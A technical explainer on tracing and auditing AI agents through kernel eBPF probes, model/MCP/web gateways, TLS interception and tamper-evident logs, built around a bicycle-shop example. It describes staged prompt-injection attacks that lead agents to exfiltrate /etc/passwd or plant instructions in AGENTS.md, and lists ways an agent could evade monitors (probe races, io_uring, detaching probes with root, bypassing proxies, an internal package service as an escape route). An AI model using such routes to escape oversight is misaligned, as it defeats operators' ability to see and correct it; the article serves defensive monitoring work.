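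Anthropic's customers are developers who want to know why an agent failed, so the company has a commercial reason to offer this. A parts supplier has much less reason to build the same thing for one bicycle shop. If an agent fills in a form on a stranger's website, the agent's operator has no contract with the site's owner in which to ask for it.

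## What can the operating system see that the agent's log cannot?

The harness log and the trace each contain one entry covering nine seconds of work by the bicycle shop's script, `tidy_orders.py`. An operator who records the script's system calls can find out much of what happened in that time, even though nobody added tracing code to the script.

The operating system can record far more detail than the agent's log. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) recorded five rounds of a coding agent's loop in ten seconds. The developer received a single response. The kernel events included several outgoing connections and 64 uses of `execve`, the system call that starts a new program, while a harness log would presumably have listed five commands. Both researchers work for Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring.

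Security tools that check tool calls before they run have the same gap as the harness log. With Prempti, the tool described in CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), an agent that builds and runs a malicious program leaves only the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, so CNCF recommends kernel monitoring for the rest. (CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, hosts open-source infrastructure projects.)

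### How an eBPF probe works

Most recent tools of this kind use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. Kernel modules, an older way to add code to the kernel, can crash the whole machine if they are badly written. A verifier in the kernel checks each eBPF program before it runs and rejects it if it might run forever or use memory it isn't allowed to. By default, only administrators can load eBPF programs.

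The monitoring tool attaches its eBPF program to a hook, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that point. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compare the main kinds:

- A tracepoint is a place that the kernel's developers have set aside for observers, such as the start or end of a system call.
- A kprobe can go at the start or end of nearly any function in the kernel. It replaces an instruction with a breakpoint, which interrupts the processor and triggers the eBPF program.
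- An LSM hook is a place where the kernel's security modules (Linux Security Modules) allow or deny an operation.
- A uprobe works like a kprobe, but in an ordinary program outside the kernel.

Suppose the harness is process number 4127. The monitor stores that number in an eBPF map, a table in kernel memory that persists between events. When the harness starts a shell, the eBPF program on the process-creation tracepoint finds 4127 in the map and adds the shell's number, 4180. When the shell starts Python, the program adds Python's number, 4181. The map now holds the agent's process tree, meaning the harness and all its descendants.

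The owner's browser and mail program make system calls too, but their numbers aren't in the map, so the eBPF program discards those events inside the kernel. It writes the rest to a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size in memory. An ordinary program in user space, the part of the system outside the kernel, reads the queue, adds details such as full file paths, and saves the result. For `tidy_orders.py` the saved record might look like this:

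| Process | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 4127 (harness) | New process | 4180 |
| 4180 | `execve` | `bash -c "python3 tidy_orders.py"` |
| 4180 | New process | 4181 |
| 4181 | `execve` | `python3 tidy_orders.py` |
| 4181 | `openat` | `tidy_orders.py`, for reading |
| 4181 | `openat` | `duplicates.csv`, for reading |
| 4181 | `connect` | 203.0.113.40, port 443 |
| 4181 | Exit | Code 0 |

The owner can learn from this that the script read the orders to cancel from `duplicates.csv` and contacted the supplier's server, neither of which is in the harness log. The owner still can't tell how many orders were cancelled, because web libraries often send many requests over one connection. A single `connect` could mean one cancelled order or forty.

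A probe at the start of a system call records an attempt, which the kernel may still refuse. To record the outcome as well, the monitor usually needs another probe at the end, which uses more processor time. In a test by Houssel and colleagues that created 50,000 files, a kprobe that recorded only the attempts added about 9% to the processor time, and recording the outcomes too raised this to 13%. A program on an LSM hook recorded both and added about 7%, because it could run after all the other security modules had allowed the operation.

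### Reading text before the encryption

The monitor gets the text of a message by using uprobes on the TLS library. With OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, the harness passes the unencrypted text to the function `SSL_write`.

*Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer, 2026) explains how the kernel installs a uprobe. When a program maps the library's file into its memory, the kernel saves an instruction from the chosen function and replaces it with a breakpoint. The breakpoint triggers the eBPF program, which copies the text. The kernel then executes the saved instruction, and the library encrypts the message as usual. For replies, the monitor places a probe at the end of `SSL_read`, because the decrypted text isn't available until that function finishes.

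The method doesn't require the agent's developers to cooperate, which makes it useful for closed-source agents. The traffic also remains encrypted on the network. AgentSight, the monitor by Zheng and colleagues, can turn the model calls it captures into OpenTelemetry spans, so an agent with no tracing of its own can appear in the operator's usual tracing software.

### Falco, Tracee and Tetragon

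Falco, Tracee and Cilium Tetragon are open-source security tools that already record kernel events on servers. According to Falco's *Kernel Events*, Falco collects system-call events through either a kernel module or an eBPF probe. It compares these events with rules, such as one that raises an alert when an unexpected program reads a password file. Tracee comes with ready-made probes for particular security, network and system events. Tetragon filters events inside the kernel and can block operations there.

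To use such a tool on agents, an operator must first identify their processes. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex each need a different test. Codex has its own executable file, but Gemini CLI runs in the machine's shared Node.js interpreter, so its process looks much like that of any other JavaScript program. Their Falco rules then raise an alert when, for example, an agent reads a sensitive file or starts with its safety controls turned off.

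Rules that block actions are harder to write for agents than for servers. A web server contacts mostly the same addresses every day, so an operator can list those and block the rest. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (2026) points out that such a policy in Tetragon would stop a coding agent the first time it ran `npm install`, which downloads software packages. The article suggests blocking only actions that no task should require, such as loading a kernel module, and recording everything else.

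General tools also don't record why an agent acted. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a file or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Hernández and Lo Prete note that this happens inside the model, where the kernel can't observe it. A kernel record can show that the agent then read the file with the shop's supplier key, but an agent that needed the key for a legitimate order would leave a similar record.

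### AgentSight: matching the model's words to system events

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to put both kinds of evidence in one record. They argue that a monitor built into an agent framework needs constant updates because agent software changes so quickly. Whatever the framework, though, the agent has to go through the kernel to act on the machine and through the network to reach its model. Zheng and colleagues call these interfaces "stable and unavoidable" and place their probes there, an approach they call boundary tracing.

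One set of probes captures the conversation with the model at `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`. Another records new processes, opened files and connections from the agent's process tree. A program in user space then links each system event to a model response by three signals:

- **Process lineage:** the event comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event occurs shortly after the response, within a window of 100–500 milliseconds.
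- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

If the model writes `python3 tidy_orders.py` and process 4181 runs that command 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. They can disagree in ordinary cases. When the owner took more than four seconds to approve the cancellation of order B-1042, the tool call started long after a 500-millisecond window would have closed, though lineage and arguments would still have matched. Zheng and colleagues don't give a rule for weighing the signals. They claim that the signals together "definitively establish" what caused an event, but they also describe the working engine as heuristic, which seems more accurate.

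After the matching, AgentSight sends the combined record to a second language model and instructs it to look for suspicious behaviour as a security analyst would. Zheng and colleagues tried this on a prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read `/etc/passwd` (the list of user accounts on a Linux machine) and sent the contents to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step.

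AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the attack from the first web request to the outgoing data. The second model gave the record a high attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. 37 events are also few enough for a person to read. But this was one staged attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often the second model would miss a subtler one or flag a normal build.

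### A job that runs after the agent has stopped

Now suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to check for duplicate orders every morning at nine. The agent writes a script called `morning_check.py` and adds a line to the crontab, the file that lists jobs for cron, Linux's scheduler. The agent reports that it's done, and the owner closes the agent. At nine the next day, cron starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and the script cancels forty orders, most of which weren't duplicates.

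AgentSight would have a good record of the afternoon, including the owner's request, the model's reply, the new script and the change to the crontab. Its record of the morning would probably be empty. Linux started cron when the computer booted, so cron isn't a descendant of the agent, and AgentSight's filter discards events from cron and its child processes.

Widening the filter to the whole machine wouldn't fully solve this. The job ran about eighteen hours after the model's reply, far outside the half-second window. The name `morning_check.py` appears in both the reply and the later system call, so a search could find it. But a matching name is only a clue, because someone could have replaced the file overnight or created another with the same name.

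*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for this problem. The monitor also uses uprobes to capture the conversation with the model. When it recognises a new prompt, it assigns a number to the thread that sent the prompt, then uses that number as a label to track the agent's effects through the machine. A child process inherits its parent's label. A process passes its label to any file it writes, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives that label. Sockets, the kernel's endpoints for connections, get labels in a similar way.

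If the owner's request has the label 7, the morning job unfolds like this:

| Event | What receives label 7 |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the owner's request to the model | The harness's thread |
| The harness starts a shell to carry out the model's command | The shell |
| The agent's processes write `morning_check.py` and the crontab | Both files |
| Cron opens the crontab | Cron |
| Cron starts a shell, which starts Python | The new shell and Python |
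| Python connects to the supplier | The socket |

The record of the nine o'clock connection therefore contains the label 7. The owner can search for that label and trace the connection back to "check for duplicate orders every morning", even though the agent had been closed since the previous afternoon.

AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file's inode, the kernel's internal record of a file, so renaming the script wouldn't remove it. The label also distinguishes one request from another. A general tool that tracks whole processes might trace the crontab back to the agent, but if the owner had made thirty requests that day, the tool couldn't identify which one was responsible.

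### How far the labels have been tested

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent installed a cron job that later opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and linked the shell and its connection to the request that had created the job. The test used a loopback connection, which never left the machine.

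The other attack used `AGENTS.md`, a file from which coding agents read standing instructions. An agent in one session wrote an instruction into the file, and an agent in a separate session followed it when a user made an ordinary request. The resulting command only printed "hacked", but the user had not asked for it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the label on the file. In both cases, a language model then processed the record and flagged the attack at the highest threat level.

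Bao and colleagues argue convincingly from AgentSight's design that it would miss both connections, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also didn't measure how often AgentLoupe labels something the agent didn't cause, or fails to label something it did.

False positives could be common, because labels spread. In the shop's example, cron received label 7 when it opened the crontab. Under the inheritance rule, an unrelated backup job that cron starts at midnight could receive it too. If the agent had written a stock list, the accounting program that opened the list could pass the label to every file it wrote afterwards. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt, refusing certain transfers (such as replacing a newer label with an older one), and letting users set expiry times and exclude known sources of noise. How well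 these limits work on a busy machine is an open question.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) independently developed much the same method in *Agent-Warden*, but their monitor doesn't read the conversation, so it can't link an event to a particular prompt. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate program on the machine later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two types of processor and two ways of storing the labels. The application-level tracing tool they used for comparison couldn't follow the chain past the file. The runs all used the same planned sequence of events, so they are good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it stays accurate when an agent does something unplanned.

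When a child process exits, Agent-Warden also passes the child's label to its parent. This keeps short-lived helper programs in the record, but it can label a parent that never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues accept these extra links in order to miss fewer real ones.

Labels can also be lost. Agent-Warden's labels disappear when the computer restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its in-memory record of a file. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which are also in memory, so a restart presumably clears them unless another program has saved them. If the bicycle shop turns its computer off overnight, the nine o'clock job could run without a label.

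### What the monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight, and ran each task three times. Bao and colleagues used similar tasks, averaged five runs, and tested AgentSight beside their own tool. The table shows how much longer the tasks took:

| Task | AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues |
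|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The "less than 3%" figure in the AgentSight paper's abstract is the average of the three tasks, 2.9%, and it rests on small differences. In the writing task, AgentSight added 1.1 seconds to a 22.5-second run, and a language model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs. Neither paper reports how much its timings varied.

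Compilation is probably the fairest test of overhead, since it involves many system calls and little waiting for the model. With label propagation turned off, compilation took 0.1% less time under AgentLoupe than with no monitoring, which must be chance. Turning propagation on added 1.8 seconds to a 23-second compilation, so nearly all of AgentLoupe's overhead on this task comes from tracking the labels. Cui and colleagues measured an overhead of only 0.2–3.5% for Agent-Warden, but they used an artificial series of process and file operations with no model involved.

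Most operators won't reject system-level tracing over a delay of a few percent. A greater obstacle may be that AgentSight's and AgentLoupe's probes require Linux and administrator rights, and that the saved records can contain prompts, replies and file paths, which must also be protected.

### Agents that run on someone else's computer

The case for boundary tracing holds only if the operator controls the kernel the agent uses. If the bicycle shop rents its purchasing agent from a software company, the harness runs on that company's servers, and the shop cannot attach a probe there. On its own computer, the shop can record only encrypted traffic between a browser and the company's website. The company could monitor its servers and share the results, as Anthropic does with traces from its Managed Agents, but the shop would then be relying on the company's own account.

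The vendor may not control a kernel either. Some cloud services run a customer's code in serverless containers on a host that the cloud company manages and the customer can't access. According to Houssel and colleagues, the only way to capture system calls there is `ptrace`, an older interface that lets one process trace another. It is slow and covers less. It also allows only one tracer per process, so a malicious program can block the monitor by becoming the tracer first.

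An agent on the shop's own computer can also act through machines elsewhere. Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, so the shop's kernel handles only the exchange with the provider. Similarly, if the agent controls a browser that another company hosts, the shop's kernel records a connection to that company. A TLS probe might capture the agent's instruction to click "Cancel order", but the browser's request to the supplier passes through the hosting company's kernel.

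If an agent's sandbox on the shop's machine is a container, a probe on the host can record what happens inside it, because containers share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the operator would need a monitor inside it to cover an agent such as Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine.

Uprobes do not work in some more specialised environments. Kariuki and colleagues studied enclaves, areas of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system, and library operating systems, which package a program with the system functions it needs. Both may copy code directly into memory instead of mapping it from a file. The kernel installs a uprobe when the file is mapped, so it never installs one in copied code. Kariuki and colleagues built a replacement that works in Intel's enclaves in debug mode, but in production mode only software inside the enclave can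 observe what the code does.

### Ways around the probes

Even on a Linux machine that the operator controls, a monitor covers only the functions and system calls it has attached probes to. TLS functions are the easiest to miss, because Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of the TLS library and a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. AgentSight now searches the program's own file for the right functions. This doesn't work for the code editor Cursor, whose TLS functions are in a file without the usual labels and which communicates in a format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. Zheng and colleagues read Cursor's own session files instead, so the operator again depends on a record made by the agent's software.

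When AgentSight does not capture the conversation, it can still record processes and files, so the operator has a record of the agent's actions without the reasons for them. A missed prompt is worse for AgentLoupe, which starts a label when it detects a prompt. Without that prompt, later events have no label to inherit.

System-call probes also miss some activity. Linux's `io_uring` interface lets a program place file and network operations in a shared queue instead of making a separate system call for each. A program can also map a file into memory and change it there. The kernel is involved in both cases, but Cui and colleagues say that Agent-Warden records neither.

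A malicious program can exploit a probe's timing as well. Many system calls receive only the address in the program's memory where a filename is stored. Another thread can change the name after the probe reads it but before the kernel does. The log might then show that the agent opened `notes.txt` when the kernel actually opened the file containing the shop's supplier key. Houssel and colleagues report that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls (69%) take at least one such address. LSM hooks offer better protection because they run after the kernel has copied the name, but AgentSight and AgentLoupe attach their probes to the system calls.

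A monitor can also lose events when they arrive faster than it can process them. Houssel and colleagues tested four research systems that build graphs of kernel activity, and in most of the heavy workloads these lost at least 90% of the events. A fifth system, eAudit, lost none, but it only stores events and doesn't build a graph. An agent's normal work is lighter than those tests, and AgentSight's filter reduces the load further. Zheng and colleagues claim that kernel monitoring leaves no system action unobserved, but they don't report a loss rate that would support this.

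They also describe the boundaries as "tamper-proof", but whether they are depends on the agent's rights. If AgentSight's probes run with administrator rights and the agent runs as a normal user, the agent can't remove them. An agent with administrator rights could stop the monitoring program, detach its probes or load its own code into the kernel. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent hasn't gained control of it.

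A normal user may be able to damage the record too. By default, AgentSight saves its database in the directory where the operator started it. That may well be the agent's working directory, and on Linux a user who can write to a directory can usually delete the files in it. The operator should save the database somewhere the agent can't reach, preferably on another machine.

A program on the operator's machine has to go through the kernel to open a file or contact a server, and an agent without administrator rights can't remove a properly installed probe. This gives system-level tracing an advantage over the harness log, which the agent's own software writes. But a particular set of probes may still miss some activity.

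### Where the label ends

Suppose AgentLoupe has followed label 7 from the owner's request to the script and then to the script's connection with the supplier. The kernel can record that Python connected to 203.0.113.40 at 09:00:02, sent 640 bytes, and received 410. If the monitor also has a probe on Python's TLS library and is set to keep more than the conversation with the model, it may also record the text of the cancel request and the reply "202 Accepted".

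The label stays in a table in the shop's kernel. Unlike a `traceparent` header, it is not sent with the request, so the supplier's server receives an ordinary encrypted connection. Even if the supplier also ran AgentLoupe, its copy could not link that connection to label 7 on the bicycle shop's computer.

When the supplier's worker later carries out the cancellation, it makes its system calls on the supplier's machine, so the shop's kernel cannot record them.

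## What can a gateway record, and what gets past it?

The kernel record showed that `tidy_orders.py` made one connection to the supplier, which could have meant one cancelled order or forty. A gateway that can read the traffic would log each cancel request separately, without needing tracing code in the script or a probe on the shop's computer.

"Gateway" can mean several kinds of product. A model gateway handles requests to the language model, an MCP gateway handles calls to MCP tools, and a web gateway handles any web traffic that leaves the agent's machine.

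### Model gateways

A model gateway sits between the harness and the model provider. The operator gives the harness the gateway's address in place of the provider's, which in Claude Code means setting one environment variable. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the gateway then receives each request in readable form and forwards it to the provider's API. The gateway doesn't have to intercept requests because the harness sends them to it directly.

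According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, each log entry can contain the prompt, the response, the provider, the time, the status, the cost and the duration. For the shop, one entry would contain the owner's instruction and the model's call to `cancel_order`, and the next would contain the tool's result, "202 Accepted". If the agent wrote `tidy_orders.py`, the log could also contain the whole script. But, like the provider's copy of the conversation, it would not record the requests the script made unless the script printed them.

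Operators can choose not to log the text of prompts and responses. Snowflake, a data company with a gateway in public preview, has separate settings for logging this text and logging metadata. Cloudflare also lets the caller keep a request out of the gateway's stored log, apart from billing details in some cases, by adding the header `cf-aig-collect-log: false`. This is useful for a sensitive question, but the caller is the agent's own software, so the software being traced can omit its own requests from that log. An operator who needs a complete log can use Cloudflare's separate export, Logpush, which ignores the header.

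### MCP gateways

An MCP gateway sits between the harness and the MCP servers. The harness connects to the gateway, which offers the tools of many servers and forwards each call to the right one. Since the gateway is one end of the MCP connection, it can read the tool's name and arguments. Boomi's *MCP Gateway audit logs* describes a `tool_used` event with both, plus the server that handled the call. The shop's entry might look like this:

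```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:07Z",
  "event": "tool_used",
  "toolName": "cancel_order",
  "targetServerName": "supplier",
  "args": {"order_id": "B-1042", "reason": "duplicate"}
}
```

Other products record more or less than this. The fields in Cloudflare's *New MCP Portal Logs dataset and new fields across multiple Logpush datasets* (2026) include the user's email address, the server, the tool's name, the duration and whether the call succeeded, but not the arguments or the result. With that log, the owner could confirm that someone had called `cancel_order` but could not tell which order it was for. AWS can log the full request and response for its AgentCore gateway, along with the trace and span IDs that connect them to the operator's trace.

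Some MCP gateways also make the harness log less informative. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways, three of which don't show the agent all the available tools. With Strata, one of the three, the agent searches for a tool and then runs it through a general tool called `execute_action`. The harness would log each of these calls as `execute_action`, whichever tool the agent ran. The real tool's name is presumably among the arguments, which Claude Code omits by default.

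An MCP gateway on the network misses MCP servers that run on the same machine as the harness. AuthZed, which sells access-control software, points out that a developer's agent could query a production database through such a server without the gateway logging it. A gateway can cover local servers if it starts them itself, as the one in *Cartograph* (2026) does, but the harness has to use it. `tidy_orders.py` doesn't use MCP, so no MCP gateway would record its requests.

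### Web gateways and TLS interception

A web gateway can record requests from the harness, a script or a package installer. To reach a site that uses TLS, a program normally sends the gateway a `CONNECT` request containing the site's name and port, and an ordinary gateway then passes encrypted bytes back and forth. Its log would contain `api.supplier.example:443` and the time, but nothing about the order.

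To read the request, the gateway has to impersonate the supplier's server, which TLS is designed to prevent. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that contains the site's name and the signature of a certificate authority the client trusts. No public authority should give the shop a certificate for the supplier's site, so the shop creates its own authority and installs that authority's certificate on the agent's machine. The machine will then accept any certificate the gateway signs.

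mitmproxy, a widely used interception tool, documents the exchange in detail. For the cancel request it would go like this:

1. The script asks the gateway to connect it to `api.supplier.example`. The gateway replies that the connection is open, although it hasn't contacted the supplier yet.
2. The script starts to set up TLS and sends the name of the site it wants.
3. The gateway pauses the script's connection, opens its own TLS connection to the supplier and receives the supplier's real certificate.
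4. The gateway copies the site's names into a new certificate and signs it with the shop's authority.
5. The script checks the new certificate and accepts it, because the machine trusts that authority.
6. The script sends the cancel request. The gateway decrypts it, logs it, encrypts it again and sends it to the supplier.

There are now two encrypted connections, and the text is readable only at the script, the gateway and the supplier. The gateway could write this entry:

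```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:03:07Z",
  "action": "allow",
  "method": "POST",
  "url": "https://api.supplier.example/orders/B-1042/cancel",
  "status": 202,
  "destination_ip": "203.0.113.40"
}
```

Cloudflare's *Gateway activity logs*, the documentation for its web gateway, lists these fields. Cloudflare doesn't log the body of a request, except for the first 512 bytes when the request causes an error. As with the `POST` span in the trace, the entry contains "B-1042" only because the web address does. If the number were in the body instead, forty cancellations would produce forty nearly identical entries.

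An operator who wants more can build a gateway. CNCF (2026) describes one that uses NGINX, a common web server, and OpenTelemetry for the records. The same NGINX program handles requests to and from the agent, so one log can cover both.

### When interception fails

Some applications use certificate pinning, which means they accept only particular certificates for a site. They reject the gateway's certificate even if the machine trusts the authority that signed it, and the connection fails. According to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, most mobile apps use pinning.

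Interception also breaks mutual TLS, in which the client must also present a certificate. Cloudflare's gateway can't pass the client's certificate on to the server, so the server refuses the connection. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* suggests storing the client's certificate and key on the gateway to get around this.

When decryption breaks an application, the usual remedy is to exempt the application from it, but Cloudflare warns that the operator can then no longer log the application's HTTP requests. An old exemption is much easier to forget than a failed connection, which people tend to notice and complain about.

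A gateway may also receive traffic that it isn't set up to decrypt. By default, Cloudflare's gateway inspects only traffic on the two standard web ports. Akto, a security company, documents a proxy that receives all of an agent's outgoing requests but decrypts only those to listed AI providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This proxy would forward the shop's cancel request without decrypting it.

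Decryption also creates security risks. The gateway handles every password and message in readable form, and anyone who stole the private authority's key could impersonate any site to the agent's machine.

### Connection and DNS logs

Many operators will decide not to decrypt, and rely on connection and DNS logs. DNS is the system that converts a site's name into a network address. Suppose `tidy_orders.py` cancels forty orders over one connection:

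| Log | Likely number of entries | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | One, or none if the machine remembers an earlier answer | The name `api.supplier.example`, its address, the time |
| Connection | One | The addresses and ports at both ends, the time, usually the site's name |
| Decrypted web requests | Forty | The web address, method and status code of each request |

Many firewalls also count the bytes in each connection, although the published fields for Cloudflare's connection log don't include a byte count. If one cancel request takes 640 bytes, 25,600 bytes could mean either forty cancellations or one request with a long attachment.

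These logs need no certificate on the agent's machine, and they cover applications that use certificate pinning. They're good for finding destinations the agent had no reason to contact. Failed attempts may be missing, though, because Cloudflare's standard connection log records only successful TCP connections.

The site's name may also be unreliable, because the client supplies it. Anthropic's sandbox tool uses this name to decide whether to allow a connection, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the permitted list. The log would then contain a permitted name for a connection that went somewhere else.

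### No other way out

An operator can be sure that the gateway's log contains every external request only if no request can leave by another route. Configuring programs to use the gateway doesn't guarantee that. Most command-line tools obey the standard proxy settings, but Anthropic notes that Node.js's built-in `fetch()` ignores them by default and connects directly.

Default-deny network rules are more reliable. The operator blocks all outgoing traffic except the connection to the gateway. Anthropic describes a container with no network, where DNS lookups and direct connections fail and the only exit is a socket (a local connection point) shared with a proxy on the host. On a cloud service, firewall rules can have the same effect. A program that ignores the proxy settings then gets an error instead of making an unrecorded connection. The rules also cover routes nobody thought of, provided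 they apply to every kind of traffic and the agent can't change them.

Internal services are harder to control. A company might run a package service that downloads software from the internet and keeps copies for its developers. When an agent requests a package, its connection stays inside the company, and the package service makes the external request from another machine. OpenAI's agents used an internal package service as a route out in 2026. Link-preview tools and build servers can also fetch external content for an agent.

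The operator therefore has to list every service the agent can reach and check whether a request could make that service contact an outside address. Any service that could be used this way needs to send its traffic through a logged gateway too. Even then, the log entry may identify the package service rather than the agent that requested the download.

The shop's gateway also misses web searches that the model provider runs on its own servers, just as the shop's kernel does.

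Operators can search one gateway's log for traffic that should have gone through another. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* explains how to search the web gateway's log for connections to MCP servers that employees have set up without approval. The search can't find traffic that bypassed both gateways.

### Keys that only the gateway holds

Keeping the supplier key out of the agent's reach gives the operator some protection if they have overlooked a route. The agent gets a placeholder, and the gateway replaces it with the real key in each outgoing request. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes this arrangement for the company's Hermes agent, and Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announces a similar one.

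If `tidy_orders.py` bypassed the gateway, it would send the supplier a placeholder instead of the real key, and the supplier would reject the request. So any cancellation the supplier accepted with the real key must have gone through the gateway, provided no copy of the key exists elsewhere. The agent could still cancel orders without the gateway by using an old key left in a configuration file, or a browser on its machine that was still logged in to the supplier's site. This method also doesn't help with sites that don't require a key.

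Replacing a placeholder with the real key inside an encrypted request requires TLS interception, which fails with applications that pin certificates. Anthropic suggests instead giving the agent a tool that passes requests to a service outside its sandbox. That service adds the key and contacts the supplier itself, so TLS interception isn't needed.

With either method, several agents may share one key. AuthZed says that gateways often log a generic service account instead of the person who gave the instruction. To avoid this, the operator should give each agent its own placeholder and log which one it used.

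### Coverage and delay

No independent study appears to have measured the share of an agent's requests that gateways record. Zheng, Chen and colleagues measured task success, resistance to attacks and speed, but didn't check the logs for missing calls. A simple test would be to have an agent make a known number of requests from several kinds of program, then count how many the gateway logged.

Snowflake reports that when it first compared its telemetry with its model providers' bills, nearly 50% of the spending was "dark", and it struggled to tie such costs to individual engineers. That was before it had its gateway, and it doesn't report the share afterwards. Comparing telemetry with bills is still useful for model calls, because the bill comes from a party outside the operator's logging system.

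There is more evidence on delay, mostly from people who tested gateways they had built. *Cartograph* reports that its gateway added about 5 milliseconds to a call, or 0.8%, in ten trials. The percentage is small partly because each call also spent about 650 milliseconds starting and connecting to the tool server. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) gives a median of 62.4 milliseconds for a remote call through a proxy and 30.4 without one, but these figures come from a model of network delays, not measurements. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) calls its own proxy's overhead negligible compared with the 0.5 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to answer.

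In the independent test by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, calls took about 0.6 seconds through the four gateways that list every tool, 0.1 to 0.2 seconds through two others, and up to 5.4 seconds through Enkrypt, the slowest. These figures include the time the tool itself took, and the researchers didn't run the same calls without a gateway, so the results don't show how much delay a gateway adds.

A long list of tools can add more overhead than the extra network step. When the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the gateways that list every tool sent the model an average of 233,300 tokens (pieces of text) per turn, up from 8,300, and the average task took 64 seconds instead of 21. An operator who routes every tool through one gateway to get a complete log should probably limit the tools offered to each agent.

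### What a permitted request can start

If the shop has closed every other route and its gateway logs the full text of every request and reply, the owner has a complete record of what the agent sent. That record may still omit much of what happened as a result.

A supplier might offer standing orders, for example. The agent sends one request for a weekly box of brake cables, and the supplier ships 52 boxes over the next year. The gateway's log has one entry, from the first day. Or the agent might upload a code change to a hosting service, which automatically builds the program on its own servers. The build may download other software, publish a new version and email the shop's customers, and none of that traffic goes through the shop's gateway.

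Anthropic advises that if an agent has broad credentials for a permitted site, the operator should make sure the agent can't use that site to trigger other network requests. The gateway can help by refusing some requests. In an example from Cloudflare, a few lines of code log and block everything except `GET`, the HTTP method for reading data. But a badly designed service can change something in response to a `GET`, and blocking the other methods also prevents the agent from doing tasks such as cancelling an order.

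The owner has to rely on the supplier's documentation to learn in advance what a permitted request can trigger, and the documentation may omit internal rules such as the one that adds the refund.

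## Can the records be believed, and will they last long enough?

In March, the spring tyres that the bicycle shop ordered in the autumn don't arrive. The supplier says the shop's agent cancelled that order, B-1057, on 5 October, the same afternoon it cancelled the duplicate box of cables. The owner searches the harness log and finds only the cancellation of B-1042.

The supplier could be wrong, but so could the log. It can settle the dispute only if it has four properties, and no single technique provides them all:

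| Property | How the shop's log could lack it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| True when written | The agent cancelled B-1057, but the harness logged a different order number | A second record from a different writer |
| Unaltered since | Someone edited the entry in November | Hash chains, Merkle trees, and hashes stored with an outsider |
| Complete | The harness never logged the second cancellation | A second record at a point that every request must pass |
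| Still available | A cleanup job deleted the entry in January | Longer retention, and storage that refuses early deletion |

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a different text with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits.

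In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

`hash(n) = H(hash(n−1) + text(n))`

Here are three entries, with invented hashes of four digits:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `14:03 cancel_order B-1042, 202` | `0000` | `8c1f` |
| 2 | `14:04 cancel_order B-1057, 202` | `8c1f` | `37ae` |
| 3 | `14:09 place_order B-1063, 201` | `37ae` | `d902` |

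Suppose an employee later changes B-1057 to B-1042 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets `5b60`, which doesn't match the stored `37ae`. If the employee replaces the stored hash with `5b60`, entry 3 fails the check, because its hash depends on `37ae`. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every entry after it.

Anyone who can write to the whole file can do that, and the new chain will pass every check. The auditor can detect the change only with an earlier copy of the last hash, `d902`, stored somewhere the employee couldn't reach.

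Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences. To detect such removals, the system's verifier accepts a separately stored final hash and entry count as input.

A keyed hash also requires a secret key, so write access to the file isn't enough to recalculate the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on ten-entry logs, 100 times each, and the keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts, as expected when the attacker lacks the key. The tests did not include removing entries from the end of a log.

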